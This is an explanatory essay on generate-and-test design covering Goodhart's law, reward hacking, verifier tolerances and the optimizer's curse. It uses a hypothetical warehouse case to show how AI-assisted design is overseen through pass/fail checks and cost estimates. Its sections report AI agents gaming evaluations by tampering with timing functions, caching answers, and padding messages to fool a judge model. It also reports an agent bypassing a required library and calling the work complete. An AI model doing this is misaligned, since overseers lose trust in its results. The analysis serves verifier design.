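# When a design generator optimises against pass/fail checks and cost estimates

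## What a supervisor sees of a machine-made design

In generate-and-test design, one system proposes candidates and other systems judge them. An AI model, or a team of models, can now produce a candidate as large as an operating system, a chip layout or the full plans of a building. Nobody will read such a design in full before deciding whether to use it, so the supervisor, who may be a person or an AI agent acting for one, relies on a few short results.

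The generator is the system that proposes designs. A critic is a program, simulator or model that evaluates a whole design. Some critics are constraint checks, which return pass or fail on one requirement. Others return a number, such as a cost estimate, which is an easily computed prediction of something that is hard to find out exactly.

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how Anthropic's model Claude translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language into another in 11 days. The original had 535,496 lines, and the change added over a million. To gain confidence in the result, Sumner relied on a test suite with a million assertions and on separate instances of Claude that saw only the changes and were told to assume the code was wrong. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues observe in *SpecBench* (2026) that at this size, oversight is reduced to the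 test suite.

Test results can leave out a good deal about a design. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports that 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions, for just under $20,000. It had a 99% pass rate on most compiler test suites. A supervisor could not tell from that rate that the compiler produced less efficient code than GCC, an established compiler, did with all its optimisations off, or that it relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 machines.

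### The open agency model

*Reframing Superintelligence*, by the Oxford researcher K. Eric Drexler (2019), gives one of the fuller accounts of this arrangement. It divides AI-assisted engineering into layers. One layer handles communication with the client, and another turns the client's wishes into technical specifications. The core is a loop that generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against objectives and constraints, including unstated ones. Designs that pass screening and comparison with competing designs may then go into use. Drexler remarks that human engineers organise their work in the same general way.

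A later essay by Drexler generalised this into the "open agency" model, an alternative to a single opaque AI agent that both plans and acts. Generative models produce diverse proposals, diverse and independent critics help people choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen ones. Most proposals are discarded. The model describes roles, and a very capable system could fill any of them, so the division of labour does not by itself make a critic different from the generator it judges.

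The supervisor therefore relies heavily on the critics. Drexler (2019) argues that a set of AI systems can deserve more trust than any one of its members, provided the members do not collude to deceive the people they serve. Collusion is harder when there are many critics with different abilities, knowledge and roles, when they keep no memory from one problem to the next, and when a single dissenter is enough to make the deception fail. The system's designer can arrange all of these conditions, and Drexler thinks good practice would favour most of them anyway.

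These conditions guard against conspiracy, but critics can also fail together by accident. Suppose that three critics each accept 10% of flawed designs, and a design must pass all three. If their mistakes are independent, one flawed design in a thousand gets through, but if all three accept the same 10%, one in ten does. Testing each critic separately would give the same figures in both cases. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this possibility with a single hidden acceptance rate for a whole family of verifiers that share blind spots. Three copies of one model, or three simulators with the same faulty assumption about doors, are far less independent than the critics in the open agency model.

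### A thousand warehouses

In a hypothetical case, a company wants a new warehouse, and a generator produces 1,000 complete designs. Each design goes through three constraint checks and one cost estimate.

| Critic | Verdict | Intended property | Full evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation | Pass if the simulated time is at most 180 seconds | Everyone gets out in time on an ordinary working day | Detailed study by fire engineers, then drills in the finished building |
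| Floor load | Pass or fail | The floors carry the racks and vehicles that will stand on them | A structural engineer's complete calculation |
| Noise | Pass or fail | The building is quiet enough for staff and neighbours | Measurements during operation |
| Cost | A sum around 10 million euros | What the company will pay | Contractors' bids and, in the end, the final bill |

The intended property is the one the supervisor wants the design to have, and the verdict should reflect whether the design has it. Full evaluation is the expensive procedure whose result counts as the truth. The company can afford it for a few designs at most, which is why it uses critics.

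Designs that perform very differently can get the same verdict. A layout that empties in 90 simulated seconds and one that empties in 179 both pass. Three pass/fail checks can produce only eight combinations of results, and the company would consider only designs that pass all three. The supervisor can tell those designs apart only by their cost estimates. A generous evacuation margin therefore doesn't improve a layout's ranking, and it lowers the ranking if it makes the layout more expensive. The generator has the same limited information as the supervisor if it receives only the verdicts.

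Some of the designs with three passes will be false passes, which a check accepts although they lack the intended property. If the evacuation simulator treats every door as open, a design that sends half the staff out through a roller door that stays shut all winter can pass at 150 seconds and trap people in January. On the supervisor's screen, it looks the same as a sound design. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), which studies language models trained on automatic checks, proves that, without outside information about correctness, even the complete record of such training cannot reveal which accepted answers are wrong.

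*Bounded Loops* (2026), a work on AI agents that stop once a check reports success, defines the false-accept rate as the probability that a defective item passes and the false-reject rate as the probability that a sound item fails. It requires both figures, because a check that rejects everything has a false-accept rate of zero but is useless. The supervisor, however, sees only the designs that pass, and the share of those that are flawed depends on the generator as well as the check. For example, a check might accept every sound design and 5% of the flawed ones. If 20 designs in 100 are sound, about one in six of the designs that pass are flawed. If only one in 100 is sound, the same check gives about five in six.

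### Search pressure

Search pressure is how strongly a process selects designs based on their verdicts. It can come from the number of candidates, revisions or training steps, and each works differently.

In best-of-N selection, the generator produces N designs without any feedback, and the supervisor takes the one with the best verdicts. Selection doesn't change which flaws the generator tends to produce, but a larger pool makes a rare flaw more likely to appear and be picked. If one design in a thousand is a false pass with better verdicts than any sound design, a pool of ten will contain such a design about 1% of the time, and a pool of a thousand about 63% of the time.

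Iterating with feedback lets the generator revise a design after each verdict. Agents in both software projects worked this way, finding a failing test, changing the code and running the tests again. Each rejection gives the generator some information about where the line between pass and fail is. If its warehouse fails the evacuation check, it can move one door after another, resubmitting each time, and stop at the first layout that passes. That layout will often be just inside the limit. It may pass because people really would leave faster or because of a quirk in the simulator, and the generator stops in either case.

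Training on the verdict goes further and alters the generator itself, so that designs like the ones that passed become more probable in future. Moya and colleagues work out what this does in a simplified setting where the check never rejects a correct answer. Write *p* for the probability that the generator's output passes and *q* for the share of passing outputs that are false passes. The probability of a correct output is then *p*(1 − *q*), while training rewards *p* alone. Let *p* rise from 0.5 to 0.8 while *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.5: the pass rate looks much better, and correct outputs have fallen from 45% to 40%. In general, correctness falls whenever

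*p* × (rate of increase of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (rate of increase of *p*),

that is, when the drift towards false passes costs more than the rising pass rate brings in. There is also a feedback loop. False passes push on the generator's parameters in proportion to their share of all passes, so a growing share tends to strengthen its own growth. Moya and colleagues are careful to say that this need not continue, since the other forces in the training change as the generator does, and some of them can favour correct answers.

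Real projects mix training, revision and selection. A company might train a generator on past verdicts, let it revise each warehouse twenty times, and then pick the cheapest of a thousand results. Counting only the thousand results would badly understate the optimisation pressure on the chosen design.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the underlying problem in 1975. Writing about British monetary policy, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark, Marilyn Strathern popularised it, and attempts to formalise it mathematically are recent.

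The usual slogan for Goodhart's law is too sweeping. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the true goal plus an error and examines the items that score highest. With normally distributed errors, the effect is very weak. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that very large errors are more common than equally large true values, then among the top scores a higher measure goes with a lower true value. For the warehouse company, this means that the typical error in its cost estimates may matter less than the occasional huge one. An estimator that is usually within 5%, but omits the cost of the roof from one design in a thousand, will tend to rank that design first.

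Different mechanisms can produce the collapse, and they call for different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four, which often occur together:

- **Regressional:** choosing on an imperfect measure also chooses its errors, so the warehouse with the lowest estimate is probably one whose estimate came out too low.
- **Extremal:** strong selection reaches designs unlike those on which anyone observed the relation between measure and goal, such as a five-storey layout in a simulator tuned to single-storey halls.
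- **Causal:** changing the measure does not change the goal, as when a noise check counts acoustic panels because quiet buildings in the past had many of them, although the quiet came from better-mounted machinery.
- **Adversarial:** another agent with goals of its own exploits the measure, for instance a contractor's design system that has learned which inputs the cost estimate ignores and hides expense there.

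Selection alone is enough to cause the regressional and extremal variants. Manheim and Garrabrant say the regressional variant "cannot be avoided" with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that extremal failures are harder to foresee, because behaviour can change sharply once optimisation leaves the familiar range. The causal variant can look like the regressional one in the data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a learned critic that treats an answer's length as a sign of quality, so that selection produces longer answers that are no better. The authors expected their experiments to show much the same pattern for both variants. They left out adversarial effects because they judged the models of the time too weak to cause them. That exclusion is now out of date, as Zhao and colleagues describe some of what coding agents do to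 pass tests as deliberate exploits.

A supervisor who looks only for deceit will miss most designs that exploit the checks. In one older case, an evolutionary search for an oscillating circuit produced one that picked up radio signals from the oscillators of nearby computers instead of generating its own. Evolutionary search cannot plan or intend to deceive an examiner, but it keeps the variants that score well, and this circuit was one of them.

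### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) include that circuit among the opening examples in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They use "reward hacking" to mean that optimising a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for a goal, leads to poor results on the goal itself. They call a proxy hackable if, for some pair of behaviours A and B, the proxy ranks A strictly above B while the true goal ranks B strictly above A.

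Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner would rather have the two rooms. If the robot earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the kitchen still counts for nothing. A proxy that leaves something out is therefore not always hackable. Their rough rule is that the omitted details, taken together, must matter less than any single detail the proxy includes. A warehouse check that ignores locked doors clearly breaks this rule.

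Under this definition, a pass/fail check can be unhackable for comparing finished designs but hackable as a training target. If every design is either sound or unsound, and the check never rejects a sound one, then a sound design never scores below an unsound one. The check therefore cannot reverse the order of any two designs, however many unsound ones it passes. It can still misrank two generators. If, of every 100 designs, the first generator produces 50 sound ones and 50 that fail the check, while the second produces 40 sound ones and 60 unsound ones that pass, the check ranks the second higher, by 100 passes to 50, although it produces fewer sound designs. This fits the general results of Skalse and colleagues. For a finite set of behaviours, some informative unhackable proxy always exists, but over the whole range of probabilistic behaviours, the only informative unhackable proxies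 rank everything exactly as the true goal does.

Nearly every usable critic is hackable by that standard, and the definition doesn't cover how likely a search is to find the reversal. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict definition, in which something counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true goal under some ordinary, baseline behaviour. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states this definition, hacking occurs when the behaviour that scores best on the proxy does worse on the true goal than the baseline did. The warehouse company could test for this by fully evaluating the design its search produced alongside a few that the generator made before any search began.

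## Writing pass/fail constraint checks

A supervisor who writes the check carefully can rule out many false passes before the search starts. The requirement "everyone gets out within 180 seconds" doesn't specify how many people are inside, which doors work, how many times the simulation runs or how large its error may be. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) sets out an eight-part written form for such requirements. The paper is about GPU kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one calculation on a graphics processor, but the eight parts also suit a building.

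| Part | In the warehouse's evacuation check |
|---|---|
| Identifier | EVAC-01 |
| Scope | Complete layouts of one or two storeys |
| Precondition | 240 people inside, racks full, roller doors shut |
| Postcondition | Everyone is outside within 180 seconds |
| Tolerance | The permitted gap between simulated and true time |
| Reference | The fire engineers' detailed study |
| Measurement protocol | 50 runs with people starting in random places; the slowest run counts |
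| Violation signature | The pattern that gives a failure away, such as a time that jumps when one door is locked |

Veit also requires two test cases for every such contract: an implementation that satisfies it and one that violates it but passes basic tests. A check that can't separate the two is too weak or tests the wrong thing. For the warehouse, an obvious bad example is the layout that sends half the staff through the roller door. Veit treats this calibration as minimum evidence, not proof, because a check can catch one bad design and still accept others. Published accounts of designs that exploited flaws in their checks are a good source of further bad examples.

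### Designs crowd at the limit

A pass/fail check doesn't reward spare margin, so a generator minimising cost removes exits and wide aisles until the layout only just passes. Suppose it stops at 179 simulated seconds against a limit of 180, and the simulator's error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 seconds. The true time exceeds the limit whenever the simulator underestimates it by more than one second, which happens about 46% of the time. To reduce that risk to 5%, the company has to set the check's limit 1.645 standard deviations below the real one, at about 163.5 seconds.

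Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, found the same effect in a problem from Airbus. They optimised two telecommunication satellites that share a rocket to maximise the first satellite's working life, within limits on launch mass, propellant and each satellite's travel time to its final orbit. The best design was exactly at two of these limits, the first satellite's propellant and its travel time. They then let 18 uncertain quantities vary, including thruster efficiency and the amount of propellant loaded. The design broke each of the two limits about half the time, and practically never broke a limit where it had slack.

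Engineers have an established method for this, reliability-based design optimisation. In the standard statement, which *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) gives, the optimiser minimises a cost subject to

Prob(*g*ᵢ < 0) ≤ *P*ᵢ for every requirement *i*,

where *g*ᵢ is negative when the design violates requirement *i*, and *P*ᵢ is the failure probability that the engineers will accept. Sapin and colleagues compared this method with plain safety margins on the two tight limits:

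| Method | Travel time over limit | Propellant over limit | Working life (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 50.45% | 50.30% | 20.43 |
| Margin of 1 standard deviation | 17.70% | 16.39% | 20.08 |
| Margin of 2 standard deviations | 1.46% | 1.89% | 19.74 |
| Margin of 3 standard deviations | 0.00% | 0.01% | 19.41 |
| Failure probability as the constraint | 0.00% | 0.26% | 20.09 |

The widest margin shortened working life by a year. The reliability method shortened it by only four months, although each of its steps took about 100 times as long to compute. That loss is surprisingly small, because a failure rate of 0.26% corresponds to roughly 2.8 standard deviations of slack, which, going by the other rows, should shorten working life by most of a year. A supervisor shouldn't count on so small a loss elsewhere. But the general criticism of fixed safety factors is well supported. According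 to *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021), they usually make designs too conservative, and badly chosen ones can still leave a design unreliable, because they ignore how the uncertainty is distributed.

A margin is also only as reliable as the error estimate behind it. *Cutting the Double Loop* (2018) shows that when engineers treat estimated quantities as exact, the resulting designs meet the reliability requirement only on average. Its remedy is a further margin that shrinks as the number of samples grows. If the warehouse company based its 10-second error estimate on a dozen comparisons between simulated and real evacuations, the true figure could well be 14 seconds, in which case the check's limit should be 157 seconds.

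All of this assumes that nobody has searched for favourable errors. This is reasonable for the satellites, because much of the uncertainty concerns events after the design is finished, such as propellant loading, which an optimiser can't control. But a simulator's error depends on the layout, so a generator can come across layouts where the error is favourable. A layout with a true time of 185 seconds has only a 1.6% chance of a simulated time below 163.5 seconds. If the generator tries 20 small variations of it, each with an independent error, the chance that at least one passes is 27%.

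### Tolerances that let wrong answers through

Many checks compare a result with a known correct answer and accept small differences. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that KernelBench, a popular benchmark for AI-written kernels, accepts differences that are too large for some of its problems. With 16-bit numbers, it accepts an output whose entries are within about 0.01 of the correct ones. One of its problems is softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. The rows have 393,216 entries, so a correct entry is around 0.0000025, about 4,000 times smaller than the tolerance. An output of all zeros therefore passes, as it does on 4 of the 60 problems that Agarwal and colleagues examined.

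Two kernels in the researchers' own results had passed this way. One wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored as 283 times faster than the baseline. They investigated it only because that speed was physically impossible. The other applied softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 entries, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. It scored as 1.74 times faster, and for two days they thought it was their best result. The second case is perhaps more worrying for large designs, because a 1.74-fold speed-up is too plausible to prompt a check.

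Neither kernel set off the benchmark's cheating detector, which looks for calls to existing libraries. Both kernels were ordinary samples from a language model, and nobody had optimised them against the check.

Agarwal and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with an error relative to the size of the correct output. They also compared how much of the output each kernel wrote with how much the reference wrote, and tested properties that every correct answer has, such as rows that add up to 1. Even so, in one of the 12 problems they wrote themselves, the largest correct value was 0.0125, barely above the old tolerance. Stricter checks can also make correct kernels look wrong; for example, a badly set relative error made three appear to be off by a factor of a hundred billion. Running a hand-written kernel known to be correct through the whole procedure exposed four of the team's ten measurement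 mistakes.

The floor-load check could have the same defect. If it lets every part sag by up to 20 millimetres, that limit is reasonable for a ten-metre beam but far too lenient for a one-metre bracket.

Sources disagree somewhat on how to choose a tolerance. Veit warns against setting it to an existing implementation's measured error, because the check then only tests whether a design is as good as that implementation. Veit instead derives tolerances from the number format, the calculation's sensitivity to small errors and the accuracy that later use requires. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a kernel benchmark from the chipmaker NVIDIA, relies more on measurement. It runs the reference repeatedly on random inputs and allows 1.25 times the absolute tolerance the reference needed. Both approaches are useful, because repeated runs give the tightest tolerance that won't reject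 correct work for noise, and the intended use gives the loosest acceptable one. If correct work needs a larger tolerance than the intended use allows, the measurement is too noisy to serve as a check.

### Conditions and measurements that differ from real use

A check covers only the conditions it runs under. Veit cites a hardware comparison where about 1,700 out-of-range memory accesses raised errors on NVIDIA and Intel chips but not on AMD's. Testing on AMD alone would therefore have accepted programs that fail elsewhere. If the test cases are fixed, a program can even pass by hard-coding the answers.

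The measurement itself can also contain shortcuts. In SOL-ExecBench, AI agents rewrote calculations taken from 124 AI models to make them run faster, and the evaluator tested each submission for correctness and timed it over many runs. Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, for gaming the evaluation:

- 259 did the arithmetic at lower precision than the problem called for and converted the result back.
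- 134 tampered with functions the evaluator relied on, such as the one that reads the clock.
- 100 moved work to a parallel track that the timer didn't cover.
- 67 stored the answer from the correctness test and returned it during the timed runs.

The remaining few used rarer variants. The largest group is also the most debatable, since Lin and colleagues permit lower precision where the result stays within tight tolerances. The stored answers were possible because the evaluator tested correctness and speed in separate runs, so a submission could do the work in one and skip it in the other. The warehouse company would make the same mistake if it simulated the evacuation with empty racks and calculated storage capacity with full ones. Each result would be accurate, but no actual building would have both properties at once.

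Lin and colleagues responded with fresh random inputs, several correctness trials and a test of whether anyone had altered the timing functions. They also calculated the shortest time the hardware could need for each problem, and treated any faster result as a reason to audit. A similar bound is easy to apply to buildings. If a simulation has people covering 60 metres in ten seconds, something is wrong with the simulation. The evaluator bans parallel tracks altogether, which also rules out legitimate uses of them. Because new exploits keep turning up, a person still reviews any solution before it becomes a new baseline.

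### Overloading a model that acts as judge

Some requirements are too loose for a program to measure, so a language model has to read the design and judge it. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) at Meta built a critic of this kind for AI assistants that carry out tasks in simulated phone apps. It checks rigid details exactly, such as which e-mail the assistant replied to, and uses a judge model for free text. When they trained an agent on the critic's verdicts, the agent found a weakness in search tasks, where the critic checks a single action, usually the final message to the user. The agent learned to fill that message with increasingly complicated code. In one example, the judge accepted a long set of nested conditions in place of the answer.

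Froger and colleagues added a check on the style of the message, the same for every task, and the exploit stopped in follow-up experiments. The equivalent for the warehouse would be to give the judge only a fixed form with exit widths, distances and door types, and to reject anything else unread, because free text lets the generator add padding as well as code.

Narrow questions help. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, only 53% of those accepted by a judge model alone were correct. The structured critic used the same model for its free-text comparisons, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. However, these attempts came from running various models on the benchmark, so the 99% may not hold for an agent that trains against the critic.

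### Parts that exist but do nothing

A design can contain every required part and still pass its checks by other means. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents, built on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to recreate an interactive data table as a reusable library in a different web framework, with the original table as the specification. The 222 tests clicked through a demo page that was supposed to use the library. The agents could see the tests' names and which ones failed, but not how they worked. A correct library would have passed every test.

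In six runs without access to the tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In another twelve runs, the agents could use the tests while working. They did so in eleven, all of which scored 221 or 222. In seven of those eleven, the demo page did some or all of the work itself, and the corresponding library code was unused or missing. One agent delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library and reported that the work was complete.

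To confirm this, Ma and colleagues replaced parts of the libraries with empty functions. In one run they emptied the code for resizing columns, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. In another run, whose demo page did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

Every passing test was correct about what the page did, but the tests couldn't detect where the behaviour came from. Instructions didn't make up for this. The task required reusable parts in every run, and in six of the twelve runs the agents also read that the tests were a development aid and not the goal. The GPT-5.5 agent ran the tests in two of its three runs with that warning, and bypassed the library in both. The Claude agent bypassed it only in runs without the warning. The study covered only two agents and one task, so it can't establish how common this is, but it provides a test that works on almost any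 design.

The supervisor removes a part and runs the check again. If the verdict stays the same, either the part does nothing or the check never tests it. In the warehouse, the company could delete an emergency exit from the model and see whether the evacuation time changes. To test a reserve pump this way, the company has to switch off the main pump first, because removing the reserve changes nothing while the main pump works.

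### How much a pass is worth

A design that passes a check is less likely to be good when good designs are rare. For example, if 10 of 1,000 candidates are good, a check might pass all 10 of them and 2% of the 990 bad ones, which is about 20. Only a third of the designs that pass are then good, even though the check judged about 98% of the candidates correctly.

Published accuracy figures therefore don't carry over to a different mix of designs. In Gaia2, 53% of the attempts the judge model passed were correct. Judging by the other published figures, about three in ten of all attempts were correct, and the judge accepted a third of the wrong ones. If only 1% of attempts had been correct, then at the same error rates fewer than 3% of the judge's passes would have been correct. For the structured critic, the share would have fallen from 99% to about two-thirds.

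The usual remedy is to add checks and require a design to pass every one. A generator then can't offset a dangerous evacuation with a very low noise level, as it could if the company added the scores together. If the checks make mistakes independently, a second check like the first leaves, on average, fewer than one of the 20 bad designs, and 96% of the designs that pass are good. Only 50% are good if the second check catches just half of the 20.

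Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, measured how often models trick such checks. They trained language models to follow instructions, using scripts to check properties such as format and length and a judge model to check properties such as style, all joined with AND. Asked for a blog title in double angle brackets, a model might return only the word "title" in the brackets, which passes a script that checks for brackets. To count such tricks, they used separate trap instructions that had no influence on the training. The trick rate reached 66% with scripts alone. Adding a further check on whether the answer did what the user wanted cut the rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. About half of the tricks remained because checks joined with AND still pass an answer if none of them detects its flaw.

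It also has drawbacks. If ten checks each wrongly reject 5% of good designs, independently of one another, only 60% of good designs get through. The risk of breaking at least one limit also grows with the number of limits a design sits at. The satellites' two tight limits depend on almost entirely different uncertain quantities, so the design without margins had only about a one in four chance of meeting both. If the warehouse sits at three limits with an independent 5% risk of breaking each, the risk of breaking at least one is 14%. To keep the total risk at 5%, the company can allow only 1.7% per limit, which tightens the evacuation check from 163.5 seconds to about 159.

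### Pass/fail or a finer verdict

A critic usually computes more than it outputs. The evacuation simulator calculates a time, and the company decides whether to send the generator that time or only the pass/fail result.

| Verdict | What the supervisor learns | What the generator can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Which side of the limit the design is on | The last bit of slack, since a bare pass counts as much as a safe one |
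| Margin to the limit | How large an error the design could absorb | Errors in the simulator that make the margin look large |
| Graded score | Which of the passing designs looks best | Any region where the score is too high, with a reward for going further into it |
| Verdict with reasons | What to inspect or repair, and whether the critic understood the design | Precise directions to the weak spot, and wording that earns a favourable reason |

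More detail is nearly always better for the supervisor. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* recommends risk measures that account for the size of a failure, because they make caution better informed.

Choosing how much detail to give the generator is harder. As long as every design fails, a bare fail doesn't show it how to improve, but a more detailed verdict reveals more about the check. Van Weesep, Chankeshwara and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence is the key*, tested several forms of verdict at the drug company AstraZeneca. They trained a generator to design ring-shaped peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, that can pass through cell membranes. The critic was a model that predicts from past laboratory results whether a peptide will get through. A statistical method called conformal prediction added two values, which measure how well the peptide fits with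 known permeable peptides and with known impermeable ones. A prediction counted as confident if the first value was above 0.2 and the second was below 0.2.

One scoring rule, the raw rule, rewarded the model's predicted probability directly. The "harsh" rule gave 1 point for a confident prediction and 0 for anything else. The "soft" rule gave half a point when only one of the two conditions held. Over 350 training steps, the raw rule raised the average predicted probability from 0.51 to 0.87, but the share of confident predictions stayed far lower. The raw rule seemed to produce the most hits when judged by raw probability, but the soft rule produced more confident hits. The soft rule was also the first to reach confident predictions for half of the valid peptides, after about 150 steps.

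The soft rule's advantage over the harsh one was modest. It produced fewer distinct valid molecules on average but did better in the worst tenth of cases, and one of the 150 test cases failed with an error under the harsh rule. The differences between the rules in the number of confident hits were not statistically significant. The comparison with the raw rule is also biased towards the soft rule, because the researchers counted hits by the same standard that the soft rule rewards. They made none of the peptides, so nobody knows which rule produced more permeable ones.

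Van Weesep and colleagues also tried a smooth score, the difference between the two conformal values. It carried more detail than the soft rule, but the generator learned less from it. A likely reason is that the soft rule rewards each condition separately and gives no extra reward for pushing the values further once both hold, so training is less likely to push the generator toward designs where the critic's errors are largest.

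The warehouse company can report results differently to the supervisor and the generator. The supervisor sees the simulated time, the margin and the reasons. The generator gets half a point for a layout that simulates below 200 seconds, a full point below 159 seconds, and nothing extra for reaching 90. Designs can still cluster at the limit when the score is capped this way, but the company has already moved the limit to allow for that.

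## Using cost estimates to choose between designs

Suppose all 1,000 warehouse designs pass their checks, so the company picks the one with the lowest cost estimate. The true costs average 10 million euros, with a standard deviation of 1 million. The estimator is unbiased. Its errors also have a standard deviation of 1 million, and they are independent of the true costs and of each other. On average, the lowest estimate will be about 5.4 million, but that design will cost about 7.7 million to build.

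This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The estimates vary more than the true costs, with a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41 million. If costs and errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 1,000 estimates is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, or 4.6 million below the average cost. Because costs and errors vary equally here, half of that gap is a real saving and half is error.

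| Designs compared | Lowest estimate (millions) | True cost of that design | Lowest true cost in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 6.1 |

Choosing the design with the lowest estimate is still worthwhile in this example, since a design picked at random would cost 10 million. But as the pool grows, the lowest estimate falls twice as fast as the chosen design's actual cost. A company that budgets 5.4 million for the chosen design will be 2.3 million short.

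### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, gave this effect its name. It doesn't depend on normal distributions or on independent errors, and the proof is short. Write *C* for a design's true cost and *Ĉ* for its estimate. Let *w* be the design with the lowest estimate and *b* the design with the lowest true cost. Then *Ĉ*_w ≤ *Ĉ*_b, because *w* has the lowest estimate, and *C*_w ≥ *C*_b, because *b* is the cheapest. Subtracting one from the other gives

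*C*_w − *Ĉ*_w ≥ *C*_b − *Ĉ*_b.

The right-hand side is the estimator's error on one particular design, and the estimates don't affect which design that is, so it averages zero if the estimator is unbiased. The left-hand side is the amount by which the winner costs more than its estimate. It therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if the estimator ever picks the wrong design.

A design can be the best choice and still cost more than estimated. Smith and Winkler considered three options whose value estimates have an error of one standard deviation. If the options are equally good, the one with the highest estimate turns out worse than its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, but it still falls short of its estimate by 0.54 standard deviations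 on average. The original paper gave this last figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

### Shrinking the winner's estimate

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what similar designs usually cost. If *m* is the average true cost, *s* the standard deviation of true costs and *e* that of the errors, then

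corrected cost = *m* + *k*(*Ĉ* − *m*), where *k* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

In the warehouse example, *k* is one half, so an estimate of 5.4 million becomes 7.7 million. The formula doesn't have to include the number of designs, because having more designs already lowers the winning estimate.

If every estimate is equally uncertain, the correction changes the budget but not which design to choose. It can change the choice when some estimates are more certain than others. Suppose design A is estimated to cost 6 million, with the usual error of 1 million. Design B is estimated to cost 6.5 million, with an error of 0.5 million because it uses standard parts with known prices. The corrected costs are 8 million for A and 7.2 million for B.

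The company can find *k* from its own records by plotting final bills against first estimates and taking the slope of the best-fitting line. It may have built only the designs with low estimates, but selecting on the estimate doesn't bias the slope as long as the relation is a straight line.

The correction fails when a few errors are huge. Suppose the estimator omits the roof from one design in a thousand, which makes the estimate 6 million too low. If the pool contains such a design, it will usually have the lowest estimate. That estimate will be around 4 million, which the formula raises to 7 million, although the warehouse will cost about 10 million. A fuller calculation that allows for missing roofs gives an 89% chance that an estimate of 4 million omits the roof, and an expected cost of 9.7 million. For an estimate of 5.4 million, the chance is only 11% and the expected cost is 8 million.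 The company should therefore prefer the design with the higher estimate, but the formula favours the lower one for any *k* between 0 and 1.

Pulling an estimate towards the average cost in the records also fails for designs unlike the recorded ones. Suppose the records cover single-storey halls and the estimate for a five-storey hall is 9 million. If five-storey halls actually average 14 million, the corrected estimate should be 11.5 million, but pulling it towards the single-storey average gives 9.5 million. The estimator's errors are probably also larger for five-storey halls, and nobody has measured them.

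### Accurate estimators that choose badly

People usually judge an estimator by its accuracy across many designs. A common measure is R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and falls as the squared errors grow relative to the variation in true values. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that an estimator can have an R² arbitrarily close to 1 and still lead to the worst possible choice.

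Their construction also applies to warehouses. Suppose half of 1,000 designs cost 9 million and half cost 11 million. The estimator is exact for all of them except one 11-million design, which it estimates at 8.8 million. R² is 0.995, but the company chooses the design with the lowest estimate and so builds an 11-million warehouse. Conversely, an estimator that triples every cost has a terrible R² but always gives the cheapest design the lowest estimate.

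Ma and Zhao also bound the error at the champion, which is the design that ranks first in its pool. Suppose the errors average zero and large ones are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a pool of *N* designs, the expected error in the champion's favour is then at most

2σ√(ln *N*),

even if the errors are correlated. The growth rate is the right one, because there are cases where the error is at least a fixed fraction of this. For σ of 1 million and 1,000 designs the limit is 5.3 million. If all the designs had the same true cost and independent normal errors, the actual figure would be 3.2 million, and it is 2.3 million in the warehouse example because some of the selection goes to real savings. Growth this slow is fairly reassuring, since going from a thousand designs to a million raises the limit by only 41%. It depends entirely on the assumption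 about large errors, which the missing roof breaks.

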